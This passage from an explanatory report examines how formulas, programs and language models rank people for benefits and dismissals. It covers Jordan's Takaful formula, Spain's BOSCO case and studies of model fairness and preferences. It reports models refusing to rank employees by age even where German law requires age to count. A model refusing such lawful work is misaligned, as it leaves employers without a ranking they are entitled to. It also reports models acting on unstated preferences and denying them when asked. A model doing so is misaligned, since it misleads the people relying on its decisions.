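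The models were about as consistent with the patients, where the prompt contained a written rule, as with the homeless households, where it did not. Llama's zeta, for example, was 0.90 for the patients, 0.87 for the families and 0.93 for the single adults. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule, because a patient's blood pressure and a family's housing history are very different kinds of information. But it suggests that a written rule alone won't remove contradictions from a small model's answers.

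The hospital data also include the level a nurse gave each patient, so researchers could check how often a model given the rule assigns the same level. But the published results cover only the models' consistency.

All the models that produced full rankings in these two studies had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading models. A city can't send such confidential records to an outside company's servers, but it could run a larger open model on its own computers, put the VI-SPDAT's scoring rule in the prompt, and compare the model's answers with the correct scores, which a simple program can calculate.

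## Cash benefits in Jordan and Spain: a ranking formula and a program that misread its statute

A conventional program always gives the same answer for the same file, but that answer can be wrong. Jordan's government uses a formula to rank poor families for a monthly payment, and critics argue that the formula misjudges who is poor. In Spain, electricity companies use a ministry's program to check who qualifies for a discount. Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, found that the program rejected people entitled to the discount.

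### Jordan: 57 clues to a household's income

Jordan's Takaful programme began in 2019 with World Bank support. It pays families 40 to 136 dinars a month, about $56 to $192. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund (NAF), the agency in charge, chooses the families.

NAF first checks eligibility. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the head of the household can't work for the public sector or the military, and the household must live below the official poverty line. A car under five years old or a business with at least 3,000 dinars in capital also disqualifies a family. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. NAF therefore ranks the eligible households and fills the places starting with the poorest. The others receive a message saying they are "not among the poorest".

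The ranking follows a method called a proxy means test. Many poor people work informally, so an agency can't look up what they earn. It estimates their income from things it can observe, roughly like this:

estimated income = starting amount + (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + …

A proxy means test counts an electricity bill only as a clue to how much money the household has. A points scheme for German social selection looks similar, but it counts a child because the Act makes maintenance duties a criterion.

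NAF uses 57 indicators. It declined to publish the list or the weights, which it described as "constantly changing", but explained how some of them work. A household is more likely to qualify if a woman heads it, someone in it is chronically ill, it has more children or it lives in a region with few jobs. An older car or higher use of water and electricity makes it less likely to qualify. Each farm animal counts as a fixed amount of income.

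The government's technical description mentions ten layers of households with 100 sub-layers each. Human Rights Watch consulted two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who couldn't tell from the description what kind of algorithm it was. One of them asked whether the developers had set the weights by hand or the system had learned them from data.

An example with invented weights shows how such a formula can rank equally poor families differently. Suppose the starting amount is 300 dinars a month. Each kilowatt-hour of electricity adds 0.2 dinars, an old car adds 40, each family member subtracts 15, and a female head of household subtracts 30. All three households below have five members and live on 250 dinars.

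| Household | Electricity | Car | Members | Female head | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 300 kWh, no car | +60 | 0 | −75 | 0 | 285 |
| Q: 550 kWh in a cold flat, old car | +110 | +40 | −75 | 0 | 375 |
| R: 300 kWh, no car, Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children | +60 | 0 | −15 | −30 | 315 |

P ranks as the poorest, followed by R and then Q. NAF counts only one member of R because the husband and children aren't Jordanian citizens. If it counted all five members, R's estimate would be 255 and R would rank first.

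### Where the clues mislead

Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, 36 of whom had applied for Takaful. Nearly everyone it asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kWh a month, compared with a median of 300. It also cites a study of Amman in which almost three quarters of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in poorly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. This evidence shows that the indicator can be misleading for particular families, but not that it is wrong on average, because the interviewees weren't a random sample and richer households may use even more electricity. Including electricity could make the ranking more accurate overall and still rank poor people in cold flats too low.

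Cars cause a similar problem. In Burbaita, a village in one of the poorest parts of the south, people use very old cars to fetch water from the valley. Some put their cars in someone else's name before applying, so for these families the indicator no longer measured even car ownership. One local activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his name.

The application form can distort the ranking too. If an applicant declares an income above the formula's estimate, NAF uses the declared figure. Several applicants reported that the website rejected forms on which their expenses exceeded their income. NAF disputed this and said it allowed a gap of about 20 per cent. It had introduced the limit because many applicants declared high expenses and no income.

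Even by NAF's account, some people couldn't enter their true figures. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of 460, 84 per cent more, so he lowered his expenses on the form. A father of four who had lost his job declared 300 dinars of income that he didn't have. If the formula's estimate for his family was below 300, the false figure determined their rank.

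Some of the data were out of date. One man whose application failed said government records still listed a car he had transferred fifteen days earlier. NAF visits homes, in person or by video, to correct such errors, and then runs the ranking again. These visits can introduce new problems. One couple recalled that the interviewer asked them to point the camera at "something messy" to show that they were in need.

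By contrast, NAF deliberately counts only Jordanian family members. Jordanian men can pass their citizenship to a foreign spouse and to their children, but women generally can't. Human Rights Watch calls the result discrimination. Better data wouldn't change it, because the formula correctly applies a policy that treats these families as smaller than they are.

Many of the people who blamed a car or a shop for their rejection were guessing, because NAF hadn't told them the reason. With more than three applicants for every place, some of them would have been rejected under any formula. NAF's own confirmation of how it treats cars, electricity and foreign relatives is stronger evidence.

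### The replies, and what changed

NAF answered that no single indicator excludes a household, apart from the rules on newer cars and larger businesses. It added that about 25 per cent of the families receiving Takaful own a car. This shows that car owners can qualify, but not how far an old car lowers them in the ranking. NAF also pointed families without Jordanian ID to the Zakat fund, an Islamic charity programme, which usually pays small amounts to few households.

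The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. The government's description also cites a Bank simulation, based on household survey data, in which the formula approximated poverty levels well. The formula could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about people in cold flats or remote villages. Human Rights Watch urged the government to publish how often the method leaves out poor households. Those figures would do more to settle the dispute than further interviews.

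Human Rights Watch would rather abolish the ranking and pay benefits to everyone in certain groups, such as children and older people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, less than 1 per cent of GDP. Improving the formula would change who gets the 120,000 places but wouldn't create any more.

Until 2021, a family's rank also determined how much money it received. People found this arbitrary and confusing, and after complaints NAF changed the rule so that the amount now depends on the number of family members and on circumstances such as disability or old age. The World Bank was also working with NAF to refine the formula and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023. *Technology and Human Rights* (February 2024), from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, gave the same range of payments and listed similar programmes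 in countries including Morocco, Egypt and Lebanon. NAF's explanations of the indicators date from June 2023 or earlier, so the weights may well have changed since.

### Spain: several ways to qualify

Spain's *bono social* is a discount on household electricity bills. According to the energy ministry's FAQ (MITECO, *Preguntas frecuentes*), it is open to customers on a regulated tariff. Everyone who qualifies gets it, so nobody has to rank the applicants.

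Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, sets out the conditions. A household can qualify as a "vulnerable consumer" in any of these ways:

- Its income is below a limit that depends on the number of family members and rises in special circumstances, such as disability or single parenthood.
- It is an officially recognised large family, whatever its income.
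- It lives on the minimum state pension for retirement or permanent incapacity.
- It receives the minimum living income, a basic welfare benefit.

The judgment puts the discount at 35 per cent, or 50 per cent for "severely vulnerable" households, which must meet a lower income limit. These conditions go back to a 2017 decree whose basic structure still applies with some changes, as Rodríguez notes in *El bono social en energía* (2026).

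People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into a ministry program called BOSCO. The program checks those details against official databases and reports whether the applicant qualifies, without giving reasons. The company has to follow the result. An applicant qualifies by meeting any one of the conditions, so a correct program may refuse an applicant only after checking all of them.

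### What BOSCO got wrong

Civio had built a simpler online tool to help people apply for the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts that dozens of people called the group after BOSCO had wrongly turned them down. Civio asked the ministry how the program worked and eventually received a functional description and a set of test cases. From these, it concluded that BOSCO was refusing eligible people. In court it named two groups, large families and widows.

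BOSCO wrongly requested consent for income checks from large families applying for the basic discount. A company needs consent from every household member over 14 before it can look up the household's income, but large families don't need an income check for the basic discount. The ministerial order therefore applies the consent procedure to them only if they seek the higher one. If a large family applied for the basic 35 per cent discount without their 15-year-old's signature, they should get it under the order, but a program that required every signature would block the application.

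Civio complained that BOSCO denied widows the discount. The court didn't examine how this happened, but BOSCO may have rejected widows when they failed the pension condition, without checking their income. The pension condition covers retirement and permanent incapacity pensions but not widows' pensions. A widow with a low income can still qualify under the income limit.

The legal texts could also mislead a language model. CNMC's *Escrito de contestación a un PARTICULAR sobre la consulta*, a regulator's reply to a 2012 enquiry, shows that the discount's original 2009 rules did name widow's pensioners. A model that relied on the old rules would put widows in the wrong category, though it might reach the right result for those with low incomes.

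No court has confirmed the errors. The judge who first heard the case called the allegation unfounded because the ministry's documents showed how the program worked. The judge added that if BOSCO lacked the data to decide, the applicant was not refused and could send in papers. But in the version of the order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes, the company must reject the application when data is missing and pass on the program's reason. The case for an error is therefore fairly strong for large families, since anyone can compare what BOSCO requires with the order. For widows, it depends more on Civio's account.

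There is also no count of the people affected. Civio reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount, but it also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals.

### Seven years to get the code

Civio first asked for BOSCO's source code in September 2018. Spain's transparency council gave Civio the other documents but not the code, and two courts agreed. On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court overturned these decisions and ordered the government to provide the code.

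The government argued that copyright protected the program. Civio replied that BOSCO was in effect a translation of the law into computer language, and nobody can own the copyright in a law. The judges agreed with the government, and Civio conceded the point at the hearing. But the judges held that copyright doesn't automatically defeat a request for public information. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, which matters little for a program that a ministry wrote to carry out a public duty. The government could also forbid Civio to pass the code on or use it for anything else.

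The security argument against publishing the code was more serious. BOSCO connects to tax and social security records, and its database shows who has a disability or has suffered domestic violence. A ministry official testified that attackers could study the code for weaknesses unknown to its developers. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that publishing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

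The judges accepted that the risk was real. But if a risk common to all programs justified secrecy, the government could keep every program secret, whereas the transparency law requires it to weigh the interests in each case. They noted that the code contains no personal data and that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses early. Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

On the other side, the judges weighed the interests of people who are refused without reasons and have no way to find them out. An error in an automated system also recurs in every similar case. The government had objected that anyone refused could prove they met the legal conditions without knowing how the program worked. The judges found the program's functional description insufficient, because only the code would allow an exact comparison with the law.

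The ruling gave Civio access so that it could look for errors, but did not decide whether there were any. In *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio calls the ruling a key precedent for other public systems.

### Which fault would be harder to find in a language model

Access to code would help less in Jordan. Even if NAF published all 57 indicators with their weights, and an auditor confirmed that the program applied them correctly, people would still disagree about whether an old car is a sign of wealth. To settle that, someone would have to visit a sample of households, find out what they live on and compare this with the formula's estimates.

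The errors in Spain took much less work to find. The order gives the right answer for a large family, so a single invented application can expose the fault. Civio found both errors without the code, using complaints and the ministry's documents. This suggests that the mistakes were in the program's design before anyone coded it.

A language model could make the same mistake as BOSCO if it missed the exception for large families when reading the order. BOSCO presumably treated every such family the same way, which helped to produce a pattern of complaints, and one correction could fix every case. A language model might miss the exception in only one application out of twenty. Those refusals would look like ordinary clerical errors, and a tester would need many similar applications to notice them.

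Winning a case like Civio's would also achieve less if the program were a language model, which has billions of parameters and no line of code that contains the rule for large families. An outside group would learn more from the prompt, the legal text supplied to the model and permission to run its own test cases.

The Jordanian kind of fault would be harder to find than a missed exception. A model asked to put the poorest households first might move a family down because its file mentions a car, even though nobody chose cars as an indicator. NAF knows what its 57 indicators are, but a model could learn a preference that nobody has written down. A counterfactual test that removed the car and kept everything else the same would reveal the effect, but only if the tester thought of cars. To find missed exceptions, a tester can go through the statute sentence by sentence.

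Whether such an effect is an error depends on the law. In a German social selection, it is an error if a car changes the ranking without bearing on any of the four facts. If the rule is only to help the poorest first, the tester still has to decide how much an old car should count, and NAF and its critics disagree about that.

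## What models prefer, and why equal-treatment training can conflict with the law

Many fairness tests for language models change a person's age, sex or disability and check that the answer stays the same. If a German employer used a model that passed such tests to make a social selection, the ranking would ignore age and disability, two of the four facts that the Act requires. Germany's Federal Labour Court has accepted that counting age is lawful, so the employer could not excuse the omission by citing a fear of discriminating.

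Employees A to D from the German example show how ignoring age and disability would affect the result. Each cell gives the full total, then the total without points for those two criteria.

| Employee | 1990 table | 2000 table | 2012 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 52, 6 years' service, single | 58 → 6 | 14 → 6 | 38 → 12 |
| B: 38, 12 years' service, married, two children | 68 → 30 | 24 → 21 | 58 → 39 |
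| C: 34, 3 years' service, married, three children | 57 → 23 | 18 → 15 | 43 → 26 |
| D: 45, 9 years' service, single, one child, 50 per cent disability | 63 → 13 | 23 → 12 | 55.5 → 23 |

If the program ignores age and disability, a firm that cuts two jobs dismisses A and D instead of A and C, although D scores at least five points higher than C on each full table. If it also ignored spouses and children, only length of service would count, giving the Swedish order of C, A, D, B.

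### Fairness tests that reward ignoring differences

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models, and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as unfair. One of the 32, DiscrimEval, presents decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters and measures how much the chance of a "yes" changes with age, gender or race. A model gets the best score if that chance doesn't change. A developer who used this score to choose between two versions of a model would favour the one whose decisions depend less on age.

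The researchers built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each to measure difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it. Four of the benchmarks concern facts, such as which religious group in a country could more reasonably argue for asylum in the United States. The other four each rest on a value that the researchers state openly, for example that a harmful assumption is worse if it matches a stereotype.

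In each benchmark, half the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups and half require it to treat them the same. The model can pick the first group, the second group or equal treatment. Two measures summarise its answers:

DiffAware = A ÷ (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A ÷ (A + D + E)

For questions that require a distinction, A is the number of times the model picked the right group, B the number of times it picked the wrong group, and C the number of times it chose equal treatment. For questions that require equal treatment, D and E are the number of times it picked the first and second group, respectively.

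A model that picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the questions that don't, has a DiffAware of 0.6 and a CtxtAware of 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, has a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of 0.5. Guessing gives one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness benchmarks, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on them but rarely more than 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

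One of the eight benchmarks covers American law as it stood at the end of 2024. A researcher with legal training collected 66 scenarios by hand, and the team reworded each about 15 times. In one, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must say which item the shop could refuse to let an applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must make reasonable accommodation for religion. In another, a synagogue looking for an executive director may limit its search to Jewish candidates. American law allows the synagogue to do this but doesn't require it, whereas German law requires an employer who ranks staff for dismissal to count age.

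### Instructions that make it worse

People who worry about bias often add an instruction to the prompt telling the model to avoid it. Wang and colleagues tested four such instructions on three of the larger models, and DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The main exception was the asylum benchmark, where the researchers suspect that a model told to be less biased tended to grant one group a claim rather than deny both.

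One of the four instructions includes the words "it is NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". This misstates the law on German dismissals. An employer who copied it from an American guide would be telling the model to make the mistake shown in the table.

The researchers also tried the reverse, using three prompts to ask for equity or stress that fair treatment need not mean identical treatment. DiffAware rose on the value-based benchmarks, but CtxtAware generally fell, because the models also began to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't. A general instruction in either direction doesn't specify which differences count, as a statute does, and none of these prompts included a statute.

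It is less clear how much training is responsible. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers by written principles. One principle, which Wang and colleagues adapted into one of their four instructions, is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". At least one developer has therefore trained for something close to equal treatment, but this does not show that the training made models ignore lawful differences.

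However, the researchers could compare five finished chat models with versions that had only learned to predict text, and the chat versions scored higher on both measures. Some of that gain may come from being better at answering multiple-choice questions. Still, the added training as a whole evidently didn't make these models worse at recognising differences, even if one part of it tended to.

### An ability that models don't use

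Low scores could mean that models can't recognise relevant differences, or that they can but usually don't. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second explanation. A model has to decide whether a group difference matters and then what follows from it. The paper suggests that when a model must do both at once, it instead answers the easier question of which option treats everyone the same.

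Their remedy is a two-stage prompt. It first describes two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The liberty principle stands for equal treatment, and the difference principle stands for arrangements that most benefit the least advantaged. The model must answer with one word, "liberty" or "difference", to show whether group membership matters in this case before it answers the original question.

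The researchers tested the two-stage prompt on ten models and the four value-based benchmarks, for a total of 40 combinations. They compared it with a direct question, a request to reconsider, the two principles without the separate stages, and a prompt with two solved examples from the same benchmark. The two-stage prompt had the highest DiffAware in 28 combinations, or in 38 if the prompt with solved examples is excluded.

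The gains were often large. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 rose from 12 to 79 per cent on the affirmative action benchmark, which asks whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 17 to 42 per cent on the benchmark about stereotypes. The low starting points show that the problem persisted in models from 2026.

However, all models had to reply with a single letter, so they had little chance to consider a difference before answering. The direct question may therefore have been an unusually weak baseline. A model that writes out its reasoning first might do as well without the two stages.

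### Inside the models

Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence of their explanation inside seven of the models. They kept a question the same, inserted either "liberty" or "difference" as the first-stage answer, and recorded which neurons (small internal units whose values change with the text) responded most differently. They then switched off the 100 neurons in each layer that they had linked most strongly to the correct principle.

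Switching off the neurons linked to "difference" lowered the models' DiffAware by 14.2 percentage points on average. Switching off those linked to "liberty" lowered their accuracy on questions requiring equal treatment by 20.4 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the two scores by 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively. The selected neurons therefore affect the models' performance, but the researchers had chosen them for their response to the inserted word. Switching them off would weaken that word's effect whether or not models default to equal treatment.

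In a more direct test, the researchers asked the original questions without either word and compared how active the two sets of neurons were. In six of the seven models, the equal-treatment set was more active in over 70 per cent of cases, and in Llama-3.1 8B it was more active in 1,963 of 2,000. The exception was Gemma-2 9B, with 707. On average, the equal-treatment set was also about 11 per cent smaller, and its neurons were more often active together. Both findings fit the idea of a simple default, although a smaller set of neurons doesn't necessarily mean an easier question.

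### From too little difference to too much

The count of 28 out of 40 covers only questions that require a distinction. On the benchmarks about affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the two-stage prompt had the worst average rank of the five methods for CtxtAware. GPT-5.6 Luna's published scores on affirmative action show why. It wrongly singled out a group in roughly 560 of the 1,000 questions that required equal treatment when asked directly, and in about 860 with the two-stage prompt. The prompt lowered its overall accuracy from 60 to 52 per cent.

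The two-stage prompt produced higher overall accuracy than a direct question in 27 of the 40 combinations. It did so in 18 of 20 on the two benchmarks about harmful statements, but in only nine of 20 on the other two. The prompt therefore helps with some questions, but on others it only makes models more willing to draw distinctions.

Many of the errors occur in the first stage. Half the questions require equal treatment, yet Llama-3 8B answered "difference" to at least 98.9 per cent of them on every benchmark. Kimi K2.6 did so for 0.05 per cent of the questions about cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut has moved from the decision to the first stage. For many of the smaller models, it has also changed from "treat everyone the same" to "differences always matter".

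The researchers then replaced the model's first answer with either the correct one or its opposite. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 86 per cent of the time after the correct answer and 27 per cent after the wrong one. On the benchmark about offensive phrases, the figures were 69 and 68 per cent, so it made almost no difference which answer they inserted.

This is partly encouraging for statutory ranking. In a social selection, the Act settles the first stage, so the model doesn't have to decide whether age or disability should count. But the results on offensive phrases suggest that a model given the right answer to the first stage may still make the same final decision it would have made without it.

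### How similar are these questions to a dismissal?

The eight benchmarks mostly concern race, religion and sex. Disability appears among the stereotypes, as in a question about a man in a wheelchair, but none of the benchmarks is built around length of service or dependants. Zhang and colleagues also left out the legal benchmark, because a wrong answer there could come from not knowing the law. The two-stage prompt may work on legal questions, but they didn't test it on them.

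Difference-awareness questions also ask for a simpler judgment. They ask whether one group should be treated differently from another, so a model only has to pick the right group. In a German selection, almost everyone has some points for age, and the model has to decide whether being 18 years older outweighs having three children. A model could have perfect difference awareness and still give far too much or too little weight to each child.

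Fairness tests and anti-bias instructions usually cover age and disability but not length of service. So if training for equal treatment affects rankings at all, it will probably make models give too little weight to age and disability compared with service, which would disadvantage D more than B. This is an inference from related evidence, and none of the experiments in this section measured it.

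### Layoffs, evictions and other choices between two people

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 kinds of case. In half of them the chosen person received a benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and in the other half a harm, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models read a document about each person, such as a manager's assessment. They judged each pair twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped the second time, so any overall lean towards one group had to come from the labels.

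When the outcome was good, the models chose the woman in 56.4 per cent of cases. Removing the gender field but keeping the names reduced this to 54.1 per cent. When the outcome was bad, the models were close to even, choosing the man in 51.3 per cent of cases. Ethnicity had very little effect, whether the outcome was good or bad.

The study found no statistically significant gender gap for layoffs or evictions, but with about 2,000 decisions for each kind of case, it could have missed a gap of one or two percentage points. The only bad outcome with a clear gap was blame for a couple's conflict, which the models more often assigned to the man.

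The sample prompt gives the model a role and asks for the more suitable candidate, without stating any legal rule. The layoff cases compare managers' assessments of two employees, which German law considers only when an employer wants to exempt someone from the selection. The results therefore concern facts the law excludes and don't measure the weight models give to age, length of service or children.

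Rozado recommends removing gender and ethnicity from the files, along with names where possible. That also suits a German selection, but age and disability have to stay in. An employer using a standard anonymising tool on personnel files would need to check that it left the date of birth in place.

### The advantage of being listed first

In the same experiment, the person listed first got the good outcome in 57.2 per cent of cases. The order had little or no effect on who got a bad outcome.

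The effect was stronger in an earlier experiment on hiring. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, across 70 professions. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, and the preference was significant in 21 of the 22.

Suppose a model judges every pair in both orders and picks the person listed first 63.5 per cent of the time and the person listed second 36.5 per cent. When it picks the same person in both orders, that person is listed first once and second once, so these pairs add equally to both figures. The 27-point gap must come from pairs in which the model picks whoever is listed first. Position would therefore decide at least 27 per cent of pairs.

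Most of those pairs would probably be close, because Rozado's CVs were similar in quality. German law often allows either order for close pairs, so the resulting dismissal might stand. But an employee can ask for the reasons, and the Act doesn't recognise the order of names in the file as one. If the file is in alphabetical order, the same people will benefit every time.

Rozado suggests repeating each decision with the names in random order and averaging the results. This removes the advantage of a surname early in the alphabet, but it doesn't provide a basis for choosing between two people when the model had chosen by their order in the list.

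### Poorer countries first

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) reports a preference closer to the subject of these laws. Five models played a professor who receives two requests for the same article, dataset or CV and can grant only one. The two people had the same academic rank but came from different countries. The experiment used 307,200 prompts, covering 2,560 pairs of countries in both orders, three kinds of request, four ranks and five models. The method description includes no rule for choosing between the requests.

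In each pair, one country was in the Global South, a loose term for mostly poorer countries outside Europe and North America. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from that country in 87 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 75 per cent. Two small models chose that person less than half the time, Llama 3.1 8B in 30 per cent of cases and Gemma 3n in 15 per cent.

For the three large models, national income explained most of the preference. If the southern country was ten times richer, the odds of choosing its applicant were lower by a factor of nine to ten. When the countries had equal incomes, the estimated chance of choosing the southern applicant was 48 per cent for Claude, 60 per cent for Gemini and 35 per cent for GPT-4o. The small models still favoured the northern applicant at equal incomes.

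The large models thus seem to have learned to help whoever needs it more. They used a country's average income as a clue to one person's need, much as Jordan's formula uses an old car, although nobody chose the models' clue. This would favor a professor from a wealthy family in Rwanda over a poor student in Qatar. AlDahoul and colleagues note that helping the person from the poorer country can be a defensible way to break a tie. But if a statute has a closed list of facts and country isn't on it, doing so would still be an error.

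The conflict between need and equal treatment also appeared within a single model, Claude. It usually chose the applicant from the poorer country, but declined to choose in 3.3 per cent of its responses, typically because choosing by nationality would be discrimination. It declined in 5.7 per cent of cases when the northern applicant was listed first and in 1.0 per cent when the southern applicant was. An employer who asks a model to rank staff partly by age might likewise get a ranking or a refusal depending on the order of the list.

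The order in which applicants were listed also had a strong effect on the choices. Across all models, listing the southern applicant first multiplied the odds of choosing that person by about 4.5. The effect was most extreme in Llama, which, for requests for an article, chose the southern applicant at most 14 per cent of the time when that person was listed second and at least 71 per cent when listed first.

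The reasons the models gave for choosing the southern applicant often mentioned limited resources and barriers to access. But the models generated these reasons after making their choices, so the weight their choices implied for national income is better evidence of what influenced them.

### The wording of the question can set the standard

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, studied how models judge a division of goods. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and answered the same questions 150 people had already answered. It received a share and its own valuation of the items, but no rule for what makes a share fair.

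The criterion that models applied depended largely on the question they were asked. Three models wrote out their reasoning, which let the researchers label the criterion behind each answer. When these models saw only their own share and were asked whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether they had at least a quarter of the total value. When they saw all the shares and were asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own gain. But when no pirate would prefer another's share, the models tended to cite that fact whichever question they were asked.

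These games don't involve need or merit, and a pirate judging his own share is in a very different position from an official ranking strangers. The finding still matters for anyone who writes a prompt for a statutory ranking, because the wording may change the standard a model applies. It may judge the same four employees differently when asked "Who should be laid off?", "Who deserves to stay?" or "Who depends most on this job?", and only the last question is close to the test in the German Act.

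Models were also stricter than people. They accepted divisions without envy more often than people did, and usually rejected approximations that people accepted about half the time. Han and colleagues then trained two models on the human answers. One mostly learned to repeat the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of human data.

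### How many lives for one?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports the most dramatic figures on models' preferences. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that higher numbers matched the models' choices. Larger models were more consistent, and for the largest, the chance of a circular preference among three outcomes was below 1 per cent.

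To compare groups of people, they fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are numbers estimated from the choices. The researchers treated quantities with equal utility as worth the same to the model, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. These figures describe how a model chooses when it has been given no rule for comparing lives.

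The direction of a model's preference between nationalities is more trustworthy than the exact ratio, because of the logarithm. Suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first. One life in the first country is then worth about ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If a is only 0.5, the same gap in b gives a ratio of about 100. A model that responds weakly to the number of lives can therefore appear to value one nationality far more than another.

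Another doubt is that forced choices can make a slight preference look strong. In a pilot for *Need or Reputation?*, every model approved every request when it came alone, and strong preferences appeared only when the models had to refuse someone. This is less of an objection for the laws in question than it would be elsewhere, because an employer who has to cut one of two jobs also faces a forced choice.

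### When a written criterion and a preference differ

In most of these experiments, the model had no rule to follow, so nothing competed with its preference. Rozado's hiring experiment comes closest to ranking people under a statute, because the job description set out the requirements and gender wasn't one of them. The models still chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of 30,690 decisions. The gap disappeared when "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names and each label stood equally often for a man and a woman.

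The two CVs were usually about equally good, though, so either choice could satisfy the job description. The experiment shows that a model's preference can decide between candidates when the written criterion doesn't, but not that it can override a criterion that clearly favours the other person. Testing that would require pairs in which the criterion favours one candidate and the learned preference favours the other, such as a man who is clearly better qualified than the woman he is paired with.

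A model's preferences are a serious concern even where German law leaves the ranking open. Whenever either order is lawful, the model could favour women, parents or whoever is listed first, and no individual dismissal would reveal the pattern.

The strength of the preference also depended on the form of the task. When Rozado had the models score each CV separately from one to ten, using the same CVs that had produced the gap in direct comparisons, women's scores were higher by a negligible amount, and no single model showed a significant gap.

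## Ways to train or build a system that applies the statute

No published study appears to have trained a language model to rank people by the criteria of a social-need statute. *Street-Level AI* and Pokharel and colleagues tested models as their developers released them. Before these models existed, Rass tried in *Die Sozialauswahl bei betriebsbedingter Kündigung* to develop criteria for social selection that suit data processing.

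A developer could put the statute in the prompt, train a model on decided cases, train it to reason from the written rule, or write the rule as a program and use the model only to determine the facts. The evidence for all four comes from similar tasks, such as tax returns, criminal judgments and eligibility for citizenship.

### The statute in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the Act and the employees' details into the prompt and ask for a ranking. The same model can then apply Dutch rules to one list and Swedish rules to the next, and updating the text in the prompt is enough to account for an amendment. But this doesn't change the model itself, so its learned preferences may still affect the ranking.

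Some models may not produce a ranking at all. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 would not choose between older and younger job candidates. None of Claude's 36 answers was usable. It refused outright in 83 per cent and avoided a choice in the rest. Refusing to choose by age is often right in hiring, but the same refusal in a social selection would leave the employer without a ranking. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding the German Act to the prompt would prevent it.

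*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models penalised disabled candidates, but a German employer has to count severe disability in the employee's favour. The two-stage prompt, which has the model judge whether a difference matters before it answers, might help, though its results on other questions are mixed.

The prompt also has to contain the right law. The Act's rule on social selection doesn't mention pensions, so a model given only the statutory text could protect the employers' association's lawyer because of his age, as the regional court did. Adding judgments would fix this, provided they were still good law on the date of the dismissal. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a test on French tax law in which a standard search system never retrieved the version in force on the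 relevant date. In another test it cites, on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, nine models strongly favoured the newer law even where the older one might apply.

Rewriting the statute in formal logic may not help if the model only reads it in the prompt. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) gave GPT-4o American tax rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and found no significant improvement. Running the same rules as a program revealed more inconsistencies.

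### Fine-tuning on decided cases

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, here the facts of a case and its outcome. It can work well in law. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 2.73 million questions and answers from Chinese court documents and had another model write out the reasoning linking each question to its answer. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the result. Its average score on a benchmark of 3,462 real cases rose from 0.641 to 0.767. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a far stronger general model, scored 0.747. The tasks included identifying the relevant statute, the criminal charge and the length of a sentence, but not ranking people by need.

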